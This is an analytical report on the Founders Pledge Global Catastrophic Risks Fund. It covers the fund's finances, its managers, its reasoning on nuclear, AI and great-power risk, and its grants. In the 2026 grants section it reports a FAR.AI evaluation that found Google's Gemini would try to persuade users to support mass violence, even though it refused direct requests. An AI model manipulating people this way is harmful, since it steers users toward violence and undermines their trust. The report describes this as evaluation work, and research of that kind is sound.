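# The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund: its grants, its reasoning and how to judge its record

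## What the fund is, who runs it and what its figures show

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is a charitable fund that Founders Pledge, a nonprofit for entrepreneurs who give, opened in 2022. It pools donations, and its managers grant the money to projects on AI governance, nuclear war, biological catastrophe and relations between the great powers. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control of advanced AI. The fund is small, having received about $10.9 million in gifts by the end of 2025. It had paid out about $3.6 million by then, and the rest was still in its account.

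Founders Pledge started in 2015. Its members, mostly founders of technology companies, promise a share of their present or future wealth to charity, and many pay when they sell a company or its shares. Membership is free, and the group consists of registered nonprofits in the US, the UK and Germany, according to Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*. Staff researchers choose charities to recommend, advisers present these to members, and another team vets the recipients and transfers the money. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) reports that the community sent more than $238 million to charity that year, including more than $143 million to recommended organisations. The figure for 2022 was $66 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2022). The fund accounted for less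 than one percent of the 2024 total.

Founders Pledge had recently researched great power conflict when it announced the fund, and it gave special emphasis to international stability because it believed that stability shapes several of the largest risks at once. A pooled fund can also support projects that a single donor often cannot, because the sum is too large, the recipient would prefer several backers, or a varied group of supporters would itself send the public a signal about the organisation. It can act while a political opening lasts and fill gaps too small for traditional philanthropy. Founders Pledge aimed the fund both at longtermists, who give great weight to people who will live far in the future, and at donors who care mainly about people alive now. It argued to the second group that some work on these risks passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

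Anyone can give to the fund, including people who are not Founders Pledge members. The fund's listing on the donation platform Every.org, *Founders Pledge*, sets out the other rules. Managers review grants every quarter and may make grants sooner if an opportunity is urgent. They generally do not take applications from charities. They deduct nothing for staff time or overhead, and they are supposed to grant all the money, since the fund "is not an investment vehicle". Founders Pledge pays the managers from donations towards its own running costs. One source of those donations is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy lists a general-support grant to Founders Pledge of $2.25 million for 2023.

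Founders Pledge set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021. In a comparison of the two funds, Founders Pledge explains that this one, unlike the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, invests gifts and holds them for a time when they can do more good, which may be decades away. In the meantime, it pays out less than one percent a year. At the end of 2023 it had about £1.7 million invested.

### Who has run it

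Christian Ruhl, who joined Founders Pledge from a foreign-affairs think tank in November 2021, managed the fund in its early years and has since left. His Open Philanthropy staff page, *Christian Ruhl*, gives June 2025 as his start date there. But Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund's annual report, lists him as "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026" and names no second lead. If both are right, he helped lead the fund for half a year or more while on Open Philanthropy's staff, which would bear on the fund's independence. A mistake seems likelier. For instance, "2024 and part of 2025" would fit the June move.

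Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, came next. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, a page on the programme's work in 2025, lists her as lead, but its *Latest news* dates the announcement of her arrival to 27 January 2026, so it is unclear who chose grants in the second half of 2025. By mid-2026, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* no longer listed Prescott. It named Matt Lerner, head of the organisation's research team since 2021, as programme lead, with one researcher and one research assistant under him. The grants made up to 2024 are therefore mainly the record of a manager who has since left.

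### What it publishes

The launch announcement referred readers to a prospectus for the fund's outlook and its differences from other funders. A prospectus states intentions, so readers can now check the later grants against it. The annual reports give totals and a paragraph or two on each grant. The best source for recent grants is the table on the fund's web page, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, which gives dates, purposes and amounts and already had entries for October 2026. The same page links to research reports, on subjects from crisis hotlines to biological catastrophe, that explain the choice of problems. Founders Pledge also publishes a directory of recipients, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, but warns that it does not cover every grant and may leave out some names for confidentiality.

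The fund's figures are not separately audited. The audited statements for 2024 combine all donor-earmarked money in a single "pledge fulfilment fund", which held £111.7 million at the end of the year. They have no line for the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, and they name only recipients of more than £645,000, whereas the fund's largest grant in 2025 was $400,000. Outsiders have to take the fund's totals from its own reports and can do little more than check them against one another.

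### Money in, money out

Founders Pledge reports that the fund received $534,688 in gifts and made $322,170 in grants in 2023, which its *Global catastrophic risks* treats as the fund's first year. The organisation also reports $5.51 million in grants that its staff found and evaluated but outside philanthropists funded.

The fund makes direct grants from its pooled money, alone or together with other funders. For advised grants, the managers recommend a project and an outside donor pays for it without the money passing through the fund. In 2023, advised grants totalled seventeen times as much as direct grants. Both kinds are fair evidence of how well the managers choose projects, but only direct grants are evidence of what a gift to the fund buys. Donors to the fund paid for none of the advised grants, and Founders Pledge covered the staff time behind them from its own budget.

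The advised total of $5.51 million doesn't match the fund's table, which lists $200,000 in September 2023, $3 million in October 2023 and $2.504 million in January 2024. The two 2023 grants add up to only $3.2 million, so the total probably includes the January grant, unless there were others. But all three add up to $5.7 million.

The 2025 report gives figures for the year and for all years to date, so subtraction yields the rest.

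| Period | Gifts received | Direct grants paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (reported) | $534,688 | $322,170 |
| 2022 and 2024 together (by subtraction) | $2,138,649 | $1,574,775 |
| 2025 (reported) | $8,252,884 | $1,676,315 |
| All years through 2025 (reported) | $10,926,221 | $3,573,260 |

About three quarters of the money the fund had ever received arrived in 2025. On 3 December of that year it held $7,463,410, enough for almost four and a half years of grants at the 2025 rate. If the fund received almost nothing in 2022, as seems likely, gifts nearly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025 while grants rose by about six percent.

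The 2025 report is internally consistent. Its ten grants add up to the stated total, allowing for rounding. All gifts minus all grants comes to $7,352,961, about $110,000 less than the balance. Founders Pledge attributes the difference to exchange rates and to spending planned for the last weeks of the year. Planned spending would explain a higher balance if those grants were already counted in the total but not yet paid.

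Founders Pledge attributes the size of the balance to "strong funding in late 2025" and promises to deploy the vast majority of the fund "in the coming quarters". This is a fair explanation for money that arrived too late in the year to be granted sensibly before it ended. But the report does not break the $8.25 million down by month or donor, so a reader cannot tell how late the money came or whether one large gift made up most of it.

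### Where the figures do not fit

An earlier Founders Pledge page, *Reducing global risks*, mostly covers work done in 2024. It reports that the fund had received $5.1 million, granted $2.1 million and supported 12 organisations and projects. The 2025 totals imply that by the end of 2024 the fund had received about $2.7 million, which is $2.4 million less than the page reports, and granted about $1.9 million, which is $0.2 million less.

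The page may count money from outside the fund, but counting money given alongside the fund would not by itself explain both gaps. The page does describe such joint giving. Six members and the fund together paid $550,000 to Global Shield, an advocacy organisation, and a syndicate of donors joined the fund in a $300,000 grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Because this money goes straight to the recipient, counting it would raise gifts and grants by the same amount, yet the gap in gifts is roughly ten times the gap in grants.

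Timing is a better explanation. The page belongs to Founders Pledge's *10 Year Impact Report* (2025), which has a separate page for 2024 alone, so its figures may be running totals as of some point in early 2025. They can hardly be much later, because *Funding high-impact global change* (2026) dates a $400,000 grant from the fund to May 2025, and that grant alone would have raised the grant total to $2.3 million. The page also names Ruhl as fund manager, which fits a date before June. All this is inference, because Founders Pledge gives no date or period for the totals.

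If the inference is right, the fund held about $3 million in the spring of 2025. Over the rest of the year it paid out about $1.5 million and received another $5.8 million in gifts, which account for most of the December balance. Even without those gifts, the fund would have finished the year with about half of its spring money unspent.

Founders Pledge also reports figures for its whole programme on catastrophic risks, which are easily mistaken for the fund's. For 2025 it reports $10.8 million contributed to the programme and 15 grantees, against $8.25 million and ten for the fund. According to a footnote, the programme figure includes gifts to the Patient Philanthropy Fund and gifts that members and other large donors made directly to recommended charities. About $2.5 million of it therefore never went into the fund. The gap was far wider in 2023, when the Founders Pledge community gave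 $30.3 million to charities working on global risks, including $9.2 million to recommended ones, while the fund granted $322,170. Crediting the fund with all of that giving would overstate its grants more than ninetyfold.

### Has the money gone out in 2026?

The 2026 grants offer a way to check the promise to deploy most of the balance in the coming quarters. Founders Pledge writes in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that the fund directed over $1 million to work on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The five grants add up to $1,164,600, but according to the notes, $200,000 of that came from the Founders Pledge community, which leaves about $965,000 from the fund itself. The amount and date given for a grant can also differ between pages. The article lists $301,600 for Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that coordinates AI policy groups,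 and counts it in the first half of the year. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page, as it stood in the summer, lists $295,960 and dates the grant to July. Currency conversion may explain the difference in amounts.

The fund made three further grants in October 2026, totaling $250,000. This brings the known total for the year to about $1.2 million, a sixth of what the fund held the previous December. The actual total may be higher, because the article covers only AI and the fund may have made other grants before October. But to have spent half of the December balance by then, the fund would have needed to make another $2.5 million in grants, more than it paid out in any earlier year.

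A slow pace need not be a fault. Founders Pledge wants gifts to make larger and longer-term bets possible, among other things, and those take time to prepare. But the same figures could also result from having a small team whose lead changed twice in about a year. Grants hardly grew in 2025 even though gifts nearly quadrupled, so a shortage of money probably did not hold them back that year. The published record does not show how much the fund has received in 2026 or how much it holds now, so a new donor cannot tell how long a gift made today would wait before being granted.

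## How the fund decides what to support

Founders Pledge starts with relations between the great powers, chiefly the United States, China and Russia, and regards their cooperation as a precondition for handling the other catastrophic risks. These governments hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, drive the development of dangerous technologies and can influence weaker states. The fullest statement of this reasoning is Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), a guide for donors that Ruhl wrote while he managed the fund. He argues that a donor who shifts American policy probably shifts the policy of American allies too, and so has much more effect than one who shifts the policy of a minor nuclear power. One risk can also worsen another. For example, Ruhl worries that machine-learning systems in nuclear command could turn a close call into a war if officers trust them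 too readily.

"Precondition" seems too strong. Hostility between the great powers makes a treaty on AI or biological weapons harder to reach, but a government can regulate its own companies and laboratories without waiting for its rivals. Some of the fund's grants, such as the one to Future Matters, don't depend on diplomacy. When Founders Pledge announced the fund, it made the weaker claim that stability shapes several risks at once. That claim is easier to defend and still gives a donor reason to pay for this work.

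### From the worst outcomes to the least funded work

Within a field, Ruhl looks for features of a problem that make a dollar do more good in one place than in another, which he calls impact multipliers. In global health, one multiplier is the poverty of the people a charity helps. In nuclear policy, he thinks it is the size of the war. If an act of nuclear terrorism would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war would kill a billion, preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much, all else equal. Ruhl also argues that harm grows faster than the size of a war, because only the largest wars could bring down civilization or cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail.

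One reader of the guide objected that in the famine model of Xia and colleagues (2022), the number of people without food rises roughly in proportion to the soot. That doesn't weaken the 10,000-fold example, which requires only more deaths, not disproportionately more. His point about rarity is more serious. He cited estimates that deaths in past wars follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.6. If so, wars at least a thousand times as deadly are about 63,000 times as rare, and they account for fewer deaths in total than the smaller ones. To justify the preference for the largest wars, then, either nuclear weapons must have made huge wars likelier than the historical pattern implies, or the collapse of civilization must be much worse than the deaths alone. Ruhl takes both possibilities seriously but admits that nobody can model collapse well.

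Donors know even less about what works. Experts disagree on whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would make the world safer, and there has been no nuclear war since 1945 to test their theories. Ruhl therefore uses neglectedness as a guide. He reasons that if nobody can measure which project does the most good, cheap and useful projects are more likely to remain undone where few funders have looked. He adds that neglect counts only if funders stay away for bad reasons, rather than because the approach can't work.

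This way of choosing suits hits-based giving, in which a donor accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Founders Pledge used the term to describe a small Patient Philanthropy Fund grant for an insider's analysis of nuclear funding. The managers thought the analysis might achieve little but had a small chance of improving other funders' decisions.

Ruhl's main example of a hit dates from the end of the Soviet Union, when the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for a report by the Harvard professor Ash Carter on the danger of loose Soviet weapons. The report probably sped up a law by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and the programme that followed helped eliminate more than 7,500 warheads. Ruhl assumes that the foundations spent $10 million and deserve 10 percent of the credit for $5 billion of government spending, so each of their dollars moved $50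 of government spending. The 10 percent is a guess, and the senators were already considering legislation. Ruhl also picked the case because it succeeded, so it doesn't show the average return on such bets, which would have to include the failures.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* applies the same reasoning to pandemics. The worst pandemics would do disproportionate harm, yet governments and philanthropists who spend billions on health security disproportionately neglect them. Several policymakers Ruhl interviewed for the guide described a government too tired of COVID-19 to prepare for anything larger. One former senior US official told him that the work would not get funded without philanthropists. Founders Pledge has now found this neglect of the worst cases in climate change, nuclear war and biology. The pattern may reflect how societies handle risk in general,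 but researchers who apply the same framework to each field are also likely to find it.

### What a single grant has to show

For individual grants, Founders Pledge considers counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money), funding gaps, possible harm and timing. Its *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* cites two grants as examples of urgent gaps: $200,000 for a US-China nuclear dialogue that was close to collapse, and the joint $550,000 for Global Shield. A funding gap when a grant is made doesn't prove counterfactual impact, because another donor might have filled it a few months later.

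Founders Pledge's biological guide includes a checklist to help grantmakers consider possible harms. It covers information hazards, such as a study that tells an attacker which virus to build, and security dilemmas, in which one country's defensive work alarms another. In the guide, Founders Pledge favours measures that work against any pathogen, partly because donors can discuss them without spreading dangerous details. The fund has a timing criterion because it aims to act while a political opening lasts.

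### The right-of-boom argument

The clearest case of research leading to grants concerns work "right of boom", which deals with what happens after a first nuclear weapon has gone off. It includes keeping a war limited, ending it, protecting civilians and feeding survivors. Work "left of boom" tries to prevent first use, for example through arms control or disarmament. Some activities belong to both categories, such as deterrence, which can prevent a second strike as well as a first.

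In Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* (2023), Ruhl uses "robust diversification", an idea from Founders Pledge's climate research, to argue for moving money toward limiting the damage once nuclear weapons have been used. A donor who can't tell which strategy will work should combine strategies that fail in different circumstances and favour those that still help when things have gone badly. A plan for ending a nuclear war, for example, may be the most valuable thing anyone paid for if deterrence fails, though it will have been wasted if deterrence holds for the next century.

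To find out whether donors neglect such work, Ruhl searched the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants, in October 2022. He marked the grants listed under nuclear issues whose descriptions pointed to right-of-boom work, including doubtful cases, and also checked Open Philanthropy's database and other funders' websites. Right-of-boom work made up at most one thirtieth of the total. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told him he would be surprised if the share were even that high.

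Ruhl calls one thirtieth an upper bound because he counted the doubtful grants. The bound covers only work that the grant descriptions reveal. A general grant to a think tank may pay for a study of escalation that its description doesn't mention, and the index misses some grants, especially outside the US. The count also leaves out government work. US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, does right-of-boom work, but Ruhl could not estimate how much because of secrecy. He and Acton see the military's interest as a further reason to fund outside research, since officials who already work on a problem are easier to influence than officials who ignore it.

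The grants in Ruhl's appendix add up to about $15.4 million. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of its grants, gave about $11.2 million of this, all for research on nuclear winter and emergency food. Only two of the grants that Ruhl marked as clearly right of boom concern the conduct of a conflict: $400,000 for research on controlling escalation and $600,000 for a code of conduct on nuclear command systems. Together they make up about one part in 500 of the roughly $530 million that the field spent in the period. The share stays below one percent even if every doubtful grant is added. The ratio of one to thirty therefore understates the neglect of escalation control, the branch that Ruhl favours, and is a poor guide to the neglect of nuclear winter, which already had a large funder.

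Ruhl offers several explanations for the neglect. Some donors regard nuclear weapons as immoral in themselves and want to abolish them, whatever the size of the war they might cause. Others fear for their reputation. Acton said that people on the left avoid the subject because a controllable nuclear war would be an argument for new low-yield weapons, and that people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. These explanations support Ruhl's case because they don't depend on whether the work is useful. But he also lists the beliefs that the work is futile or dangerous, and if either belief is correct, donors were right to avoid it.

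### The two grants that followed

The advised grant of $2.504 million in January 2024 went to the Carnegie Endowment to launch a project called "Averting Armageddon", according to Founders Pledge. A second grant, of $400,000, went to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, for work on how to end a nuclear war.

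Both grants fit the plan Ruhl had published. He had estimated that a smaller project at one institution would cost $250,000 to $500,000 a year, and that $1 million to $10 million a year could transform the field. He had also urged donors to include hawkish and conservative institutions, so that the research would reach future Republican administrations. In its summary of *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Founders Pledge says that such opportunities often require active grantmaking, in which the funder helps design a project instead of choosing among applications. It gives this as the reason to donate to the fund rather than directly to a charity.

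The Carnegie grant is an imperfect test of the method because Acton, who supported the one-thirtieth figure, was not a disinterested outsider. He and his Carnegie colleague Ankit Panda reviewed the right-of-boom report, and Ruhl interviewed them together in January 2023. Ruhl relied on Acton's judgement that the neglect was real, and a year later Carnegie received the larger grant. Some overlap between advisers and grantees is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and Acton and Panda may well have been the best people for the job.

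The grants also changed the figure that justified them, so a donor in 2026 should not multiply by thirty. Ruhl's estimates imply that donors spent about $1.5 million a year on all right-of-boom work from 2012 to 2022, and the Carnegie grant alone equals more than a year and a half of that spending. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to large donors, now also invites proposals on controlling escalation and ending conflicts through its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. The fund lists these topics under "other areas", behind its main priorities, which suggests that the work is less neglected than it was but still neglected.

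### A break-even calculation

In an appendix to *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl estimates what it would take for nuclear philanthropy to compete with the best global health charities, even if one ignores future generations. He considers only wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity, and takes their probability from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. The calculation runs as follows:

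1. Assume a world population of 9 billion. A catastrophe kills either 10 percent (900 million people) or, in the near-extinction case, 95 percent (8.55 billion).
2. Multiply each death toll by its yearly probability and add the results to get expected deaths per year.
3. Assume that doubling philanthropic spending on nuclear security costs $32.1 million, the total for 2021, and lowers the risk by 1 percent for a year.
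4. Divide the cost by the expected deaths averted.

The estimate is about $1,550 per life saved, which implies about 2.1 million expected deaths a year. For that many expected deaths, the yearly probability of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be about 0.16 percent, given forecasters' 5 percent chance that such a catastrophe would kill 95 percent of people. This looks high next to the guide's estimate of roughly 1 percent a year for nuclear war of any size, since the two figures together imply that about one nuclear war in six would kill a tenth of humanity or more.

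Ruhl warns that the whole calculation depends on the 1 percent reduction in risk, which is his own subjective guess. The table varies only this guess and compares the result with the $3,845 per life saved he assumes for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets.

| Reduction in risk from doubling spending | Expected lives saved per year | Cost per life saved | Value per dollar compared with nets |
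|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ruhl's guess) | 20,700 | $1,550 | 2.5 times |
| 0.4% | 8,300 | $3,900 | about equal |
| 0.1% | 2,100 | $15,500 | one quarter |
| 0.01% | 210 | $155,000 | one fortieth |

Doubling nuclear philanthropy would therefore save as many lives per dollar as nets if it lowered the risk by about 0.4 percent. Ruhl's own break-even test uses a lower bar, cash transfers to very poor people, and measures benefits in years of wellbeing instead of lives. No evidence shows that the field clears either bar, though both seem low. James Scouras, a nuclear risk scholar who reviewed the guide, has written that analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure would reduce the danger or increase it, so more spending could even raise the risk. The calculation also covers the average effect of the whole field, including disarmament campaigns that Ruhl himself doubts, so a donor can't use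 it to estimate what $400,000 for research on ending a nuclear war will achieve.

### Is escalation beyond a donor's reach?

Ruhl's first answer to the charge that trying to limit a nuclear war is futile was that nobody knows whether such a war would escalate, since nuclear powers have never fought one against each other. A commenter on the right-of-boom report pointed out that the work would still fail if philanthropists couldn't affect escalation, even if escalation weren't certain. Leaders have struggled to control wars once they began, and fewer people make the decisions after fighting starts, so outsiders have fewer ways to influence them.

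Ruhl conceded that he had put the point badly and agreed that this was probably the biggest issue. He still expected some easy gains because so few people had looked for them. His examples were research on limiting a nuclear war with North Korea, on how China views communication during a war, and on escalation among three nuclear powers instead of two. But few people may have looked because the work isn't feasible, which was the commenter's worry. Ruhl makes a better argument elsewhere. Hotlines, targeting policies and the structure of nuclear forces all have to be in place before a war, so donors can try to influence them in peacetime, when more people take part in the decisions.

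### Would the money arrive after an attack?

Another objection is that prevention is the neglected side if donors count what governments would spend after a nuclear attack, and not only past spending. The commenter who raised this supposed a 0.1 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war in a given year and $1 trillion of spending if it happened. Expected right-of-boom spending is then 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. By Ruhl's estimates, donors spent only about $513 million in total on left-of-boom work from 2012 to 2022.

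Ruhl replied that much of the later money would come too late. A nuclear war could escalate faster than any funder can act, and new food technologies and changes in military policy take years. Financial markets might also collapse and wipe out the donors' wealth. A private donor would matter less once governments and the public were giving, whereas less than $10 million could now shape the whole field.

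The commenter accepted that money spent beforehand probably does more good, but argued that later spending could still matter. If early money does 30 times as much good, the $1 billion is still worth $33 million of spending today, about the same as the $30 million a year donors spend on prevention. Johannes Ackva, a climate researcher at Founders Pledge, thought a factor of 30 was far too low and suggested one in the thousands. He also argued that no amount of money would be enough for some measures afterwards, since two countries can't set up a hotline during the nuclear war it was meant to contain.

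At a factor of 1,000, the future money is worth $1 million a year today. Donors already spend about $1 million on right-of-boom work, so the total is about $2 million, compared with $30 million for prevention. This lowers the ratio from thirty to fifteen, but right-of-boom work is still neglected. The answer probably differs by project, because food relief can use money after a disaster but escalation control hardly can. This again favours the kind of work the two grants support.

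### Could the research do harm?

Research on limited nuclear war might make such a war seem winnable and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert who reviewed the right-of-boom report, recalled that Cold War work on escalation control was part of a way of thinking that appeared to drive the arms race. He added that people could do such work "with real integrity".

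Ruhl says the concern is valid but that accidents happen, so the world needs a plan for them. He also suggests that civil defence might discourage an attack by making its effects less certain. A reader answered that uncertainty is one of the five causes of war listed by the economist Chris Blattman. But Blattman means uncertainty about an opponent's strength or resolve, which can lead both sides to expect victory. Uncertainty about whether a strike would work may make war less likely.

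Ruhl says more research could help to settle this, but that doesn't help much if the research itself is the hazard. He also acknowledges that, within his own agenda, asking how to limit a nuclear war "often cuts directly against" asking how to keep the great powers from starting one. A donor who funds this work accepts some risk of making war more likely in exchange for a chance of limiting its scale.

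### The case for backchannel dialogue

The fund's great-power thesis leads most directly to backchannel dialogue. In Track II dialogue, experts and former officials of rival states hold unofficial talks. In Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials join them. Founders Pledge supports talks among current, former and likely future officials. This choice of participants suggests that people are supposed to meet their counterparts, test ideas in private and take what they learn back into government. The talks can also serve right-of-boom aims. For example, rival countries could exchange technical advice on protecting civilians in a nuclear war, much as an American civil defence official proposed doing with the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

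Neglectedness is again a large part of the argument. Founders Pledge estimates that dialogues involving the US receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropists, and it counts itself among the largest donors. In 2023, Ruhl knew of only one Track II dialogue devoted explicitly to strategic nuclear issues between the US and China.

The evidence that such talks change policy is much weaker than the evidence that they are short of money. In the 2023 guide, Ruhl used Track II talks on arms control as an example of a measure whose value is unknown: "Once again, we do not really know." In the fund's 2025 report, Founders Pledge told donors that their gifts would help scale up "proven" backchannel initiatives. Proving that the talks work would mean showing that officials made a different decision because of them, and confidential talks rarely leave a public record of that. The low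 funding total doesn't prove it either, because talks that achieved nothing could be just as short of money.

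## What the grants paid for and what can be shown to have followed

A reader can judge any grant by asking what the money bought, what the grantee produced, what changed in the world, and whether that change would have happened anyway. When a grant supports unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, the money buys flights, meeting rooms and staff time, and the experts may produce a joint paper. The talks affect the world only if a government adopts the paper's ideas or an official handles a crisis differently. Even then, a reader can credit the grant only if the talks would have stopped, or gone worse, without it.

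In its 2025 report, Founders Pledge explains what each of the fund's ten grants was for. It writes little about what the grantees produced and less about any change that followed, partly because several of the projects had barely begun. It addresses whether the work would have happened without the grants mostly by arguing that few others were funding or doing it.

Founders Pledge names no failed grant in that report or in its web summaries of its work in 2023 and 2024. This is odd for a fund that makes hits-based bets, many of which are expected to fail. Either the grants are safer than that approach implies, or the fund does not publish its failures.

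### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

More than half of the 2025 money paid for dialogue. The table sorts the ten grants by purpose and main risk, with amounts rounded.

| Purpose | AI | Nuclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | $640,000 | $290,000 | $930,000 |
| Research and journalism | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Capacity | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Total | $990,000 | $690,000 | $1,680,000 |

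The capacity grants paid for a government placement on AI and biosecurity through the Institute for Progress, and for AI lessons in a course for arms control negotiators. About $350,000 of the AI money went to work on the overlap between AI and biology. The fund gave nothing in 2025 to biosecurity work unrelated to AI, although it had supported such work earlier.

Of the roughly $1.2 million in 2026 grants known so far, $563,000 went to AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or is willing to do. The largest grant was $400,000 to FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, for tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU AI Office, which enforces European law on general-purpose AI, gained new powers in August 2026 and needed such tests to use them. In support of the grant, Founders Pledge cites an earlier FAR.AI test of Google's Gemini, which found that the model would try to talk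 users into supporting mass violence, although it refused when someone asked for this outright. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is a good reason to trust FAR.AI with the work, but it happened before the grant, so it can't be counted as a result.

FAR.AI may also have been able to pay for the work without the grant. It had secured over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and the fund's grant was little more than one percent of that. Other donors may have restricted their money to other projects, but Founders Pledge does not discuss this.

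Apart Research received $100,000 from the fund, and another $100,000 from the Founders Pledge community, for a six-month task force that also tests for manipulation. Founders Pledge dates the fund's grant to June, and the new powers took effect on 2 August. Unless the team had already started, most of its work came after the deadline that made the grant urgent. A third evaluation grant, of $63,000, pays for a public dashboard of test results. These grants should be easier to judge than the grants for talks, because a donor can ask the AI Office whether it used the tests.

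Future Matters received $295,960 to coordinate about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity, or about $2,300 each. It had taken over two international groups from other organisations that couldn't sustain them. This suggests that the groups are useful, but that their members weren't paying enough to keep them going. The likely benefits, such as less duplicated work and fewer contradictory public statements, would be hard to measure. The fund also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions.

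None of the five AI grants from the first half of 2026 paid for talks between rival states, so they mark a change of course. This shift coincided with a change of staff, and the argument about great-power relations does little to explain support for a European regulator. But the three October grants, all on nuclear risk, partly return to the older approach. Founders Pledge lists $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, $80,000 for work on how a conflict in space could turn nuclear, including discussions with a Shanghai institute, and $70,000 for a study of a neutral centre to monitor satellites. Even if the first two count entirely as dialogue, they make up only about 15 percent of the known 2026 money, compared with 55 percent in 2025. A donor who wants to support backchannel diplomacy can't assume that most of a new gift will go to it.

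### Rules for drones, and a paper on chips

In 2023 the fund gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, to explore an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", a set of rules to keep drones and other uncrewed military systems from starting a war by accident. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* adds that the managers advised a German fund to give another $100,000 for a workshop. Officials, officers and AI experts met there to criticise a draft and play out a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030.

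The result was CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which recommends that the US and China extend their existing safety agreements to uncrewed craft, keep nuclear weapons off them and agree on standard signals. The recommendations are specific enough for officials to use. For example, CNAS favours rules about what the other side can see, such as a craft's position and markings, because an observer can't readily tell whether a person or software is controlling it.

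There is no sign yet that either government has adopted the rules. Founders Pledge acknowledged after the workshop that the ideas "actually need to be implemented" to make a difference. Tom Shugart, who led the study, expected negotiations to be "a tough slog", according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, and thought the proposals might have to wait for a better time. CNAS warns that either side might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis. Both governments have also declined to join a broader declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, which makes a bilateral agreement seem less likely.

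CNAS had published work on similar measures in 2021, so it might have continued this work without the fund. The grant probably made the work more detailed and got it done sooner. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. That was only an impression, but it suggests few others would have paid for the work.

The fund's $250,000 grant to CNAS in 2025 supports a dialogue among experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produce much of the world's advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Founders Pledge argues that no standing forum brings them together to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Founders Pledge has so far reported only the dialogue's aims. CNAS (2025) thanks Founders Pledge for funding a report on AI preparedness, but the report appears to be a separate project.

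Founders Pledge also takes credit for research by the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university institute. It helped launch the lab with $1.86 million in 2022, according to Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*. The pooled fund granted less than that in 2022 and 2024 combined, so it can't have paid for all of it. Founders Pledge writes that in "early 2024" the lab became the first to show publicly how China's top AI companies get round American export controls on chips. The date looks wrong, because the paper matching this description analyses a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024.

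In that paper, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, worked out from Tencent's published code which chips it could have used:

1. The code relies on a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips.
2. It uses a number format that Nvidia has supported only since its Ampere generation.
3. It sets up direct transfers between chips, which Nvidia allows only on its data-centre models.

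This left a few modern data-centre chips, including the H20, which Tencent named in its own notes. But US rules allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China, so Tencent had got round the purpose of the controls without breaking them. The paper's evidence on restricted chips comes mainly from Tencent's disclosures about other models and from earlier press reports. Some of those chips may also have been bought legally, since Chinese companies could buy the A100 before the controls began.

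The paper's subtitle refers to the "futility" of hardware controls, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Better software makes strong chips more useful as well as weak ones, so a country with better software and strong chips can still stay ahead. Founders Pledge doesn't report that the paper changed US policy. Donors might also disagree about whether looser controls would make the world safer, so influence alone would not make the paper a success.

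### The US-China talks on AI

INHR, a nonprofit that organises unofficial talks, received $200,000 in 2025 for discussions among American, Chinese and other experts. Its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), the clearest product of any 2025 grantee, contains 20 proposals for preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, including INHR and bodies from the US, China, Russia and India. They want makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, and they warn evaluators against building a dangerous molecule in the laboratory just to confirm that an AI model can design one. INHR credits Founders Pledge with enabling the wider dialogue on military AI that led to the proposals.

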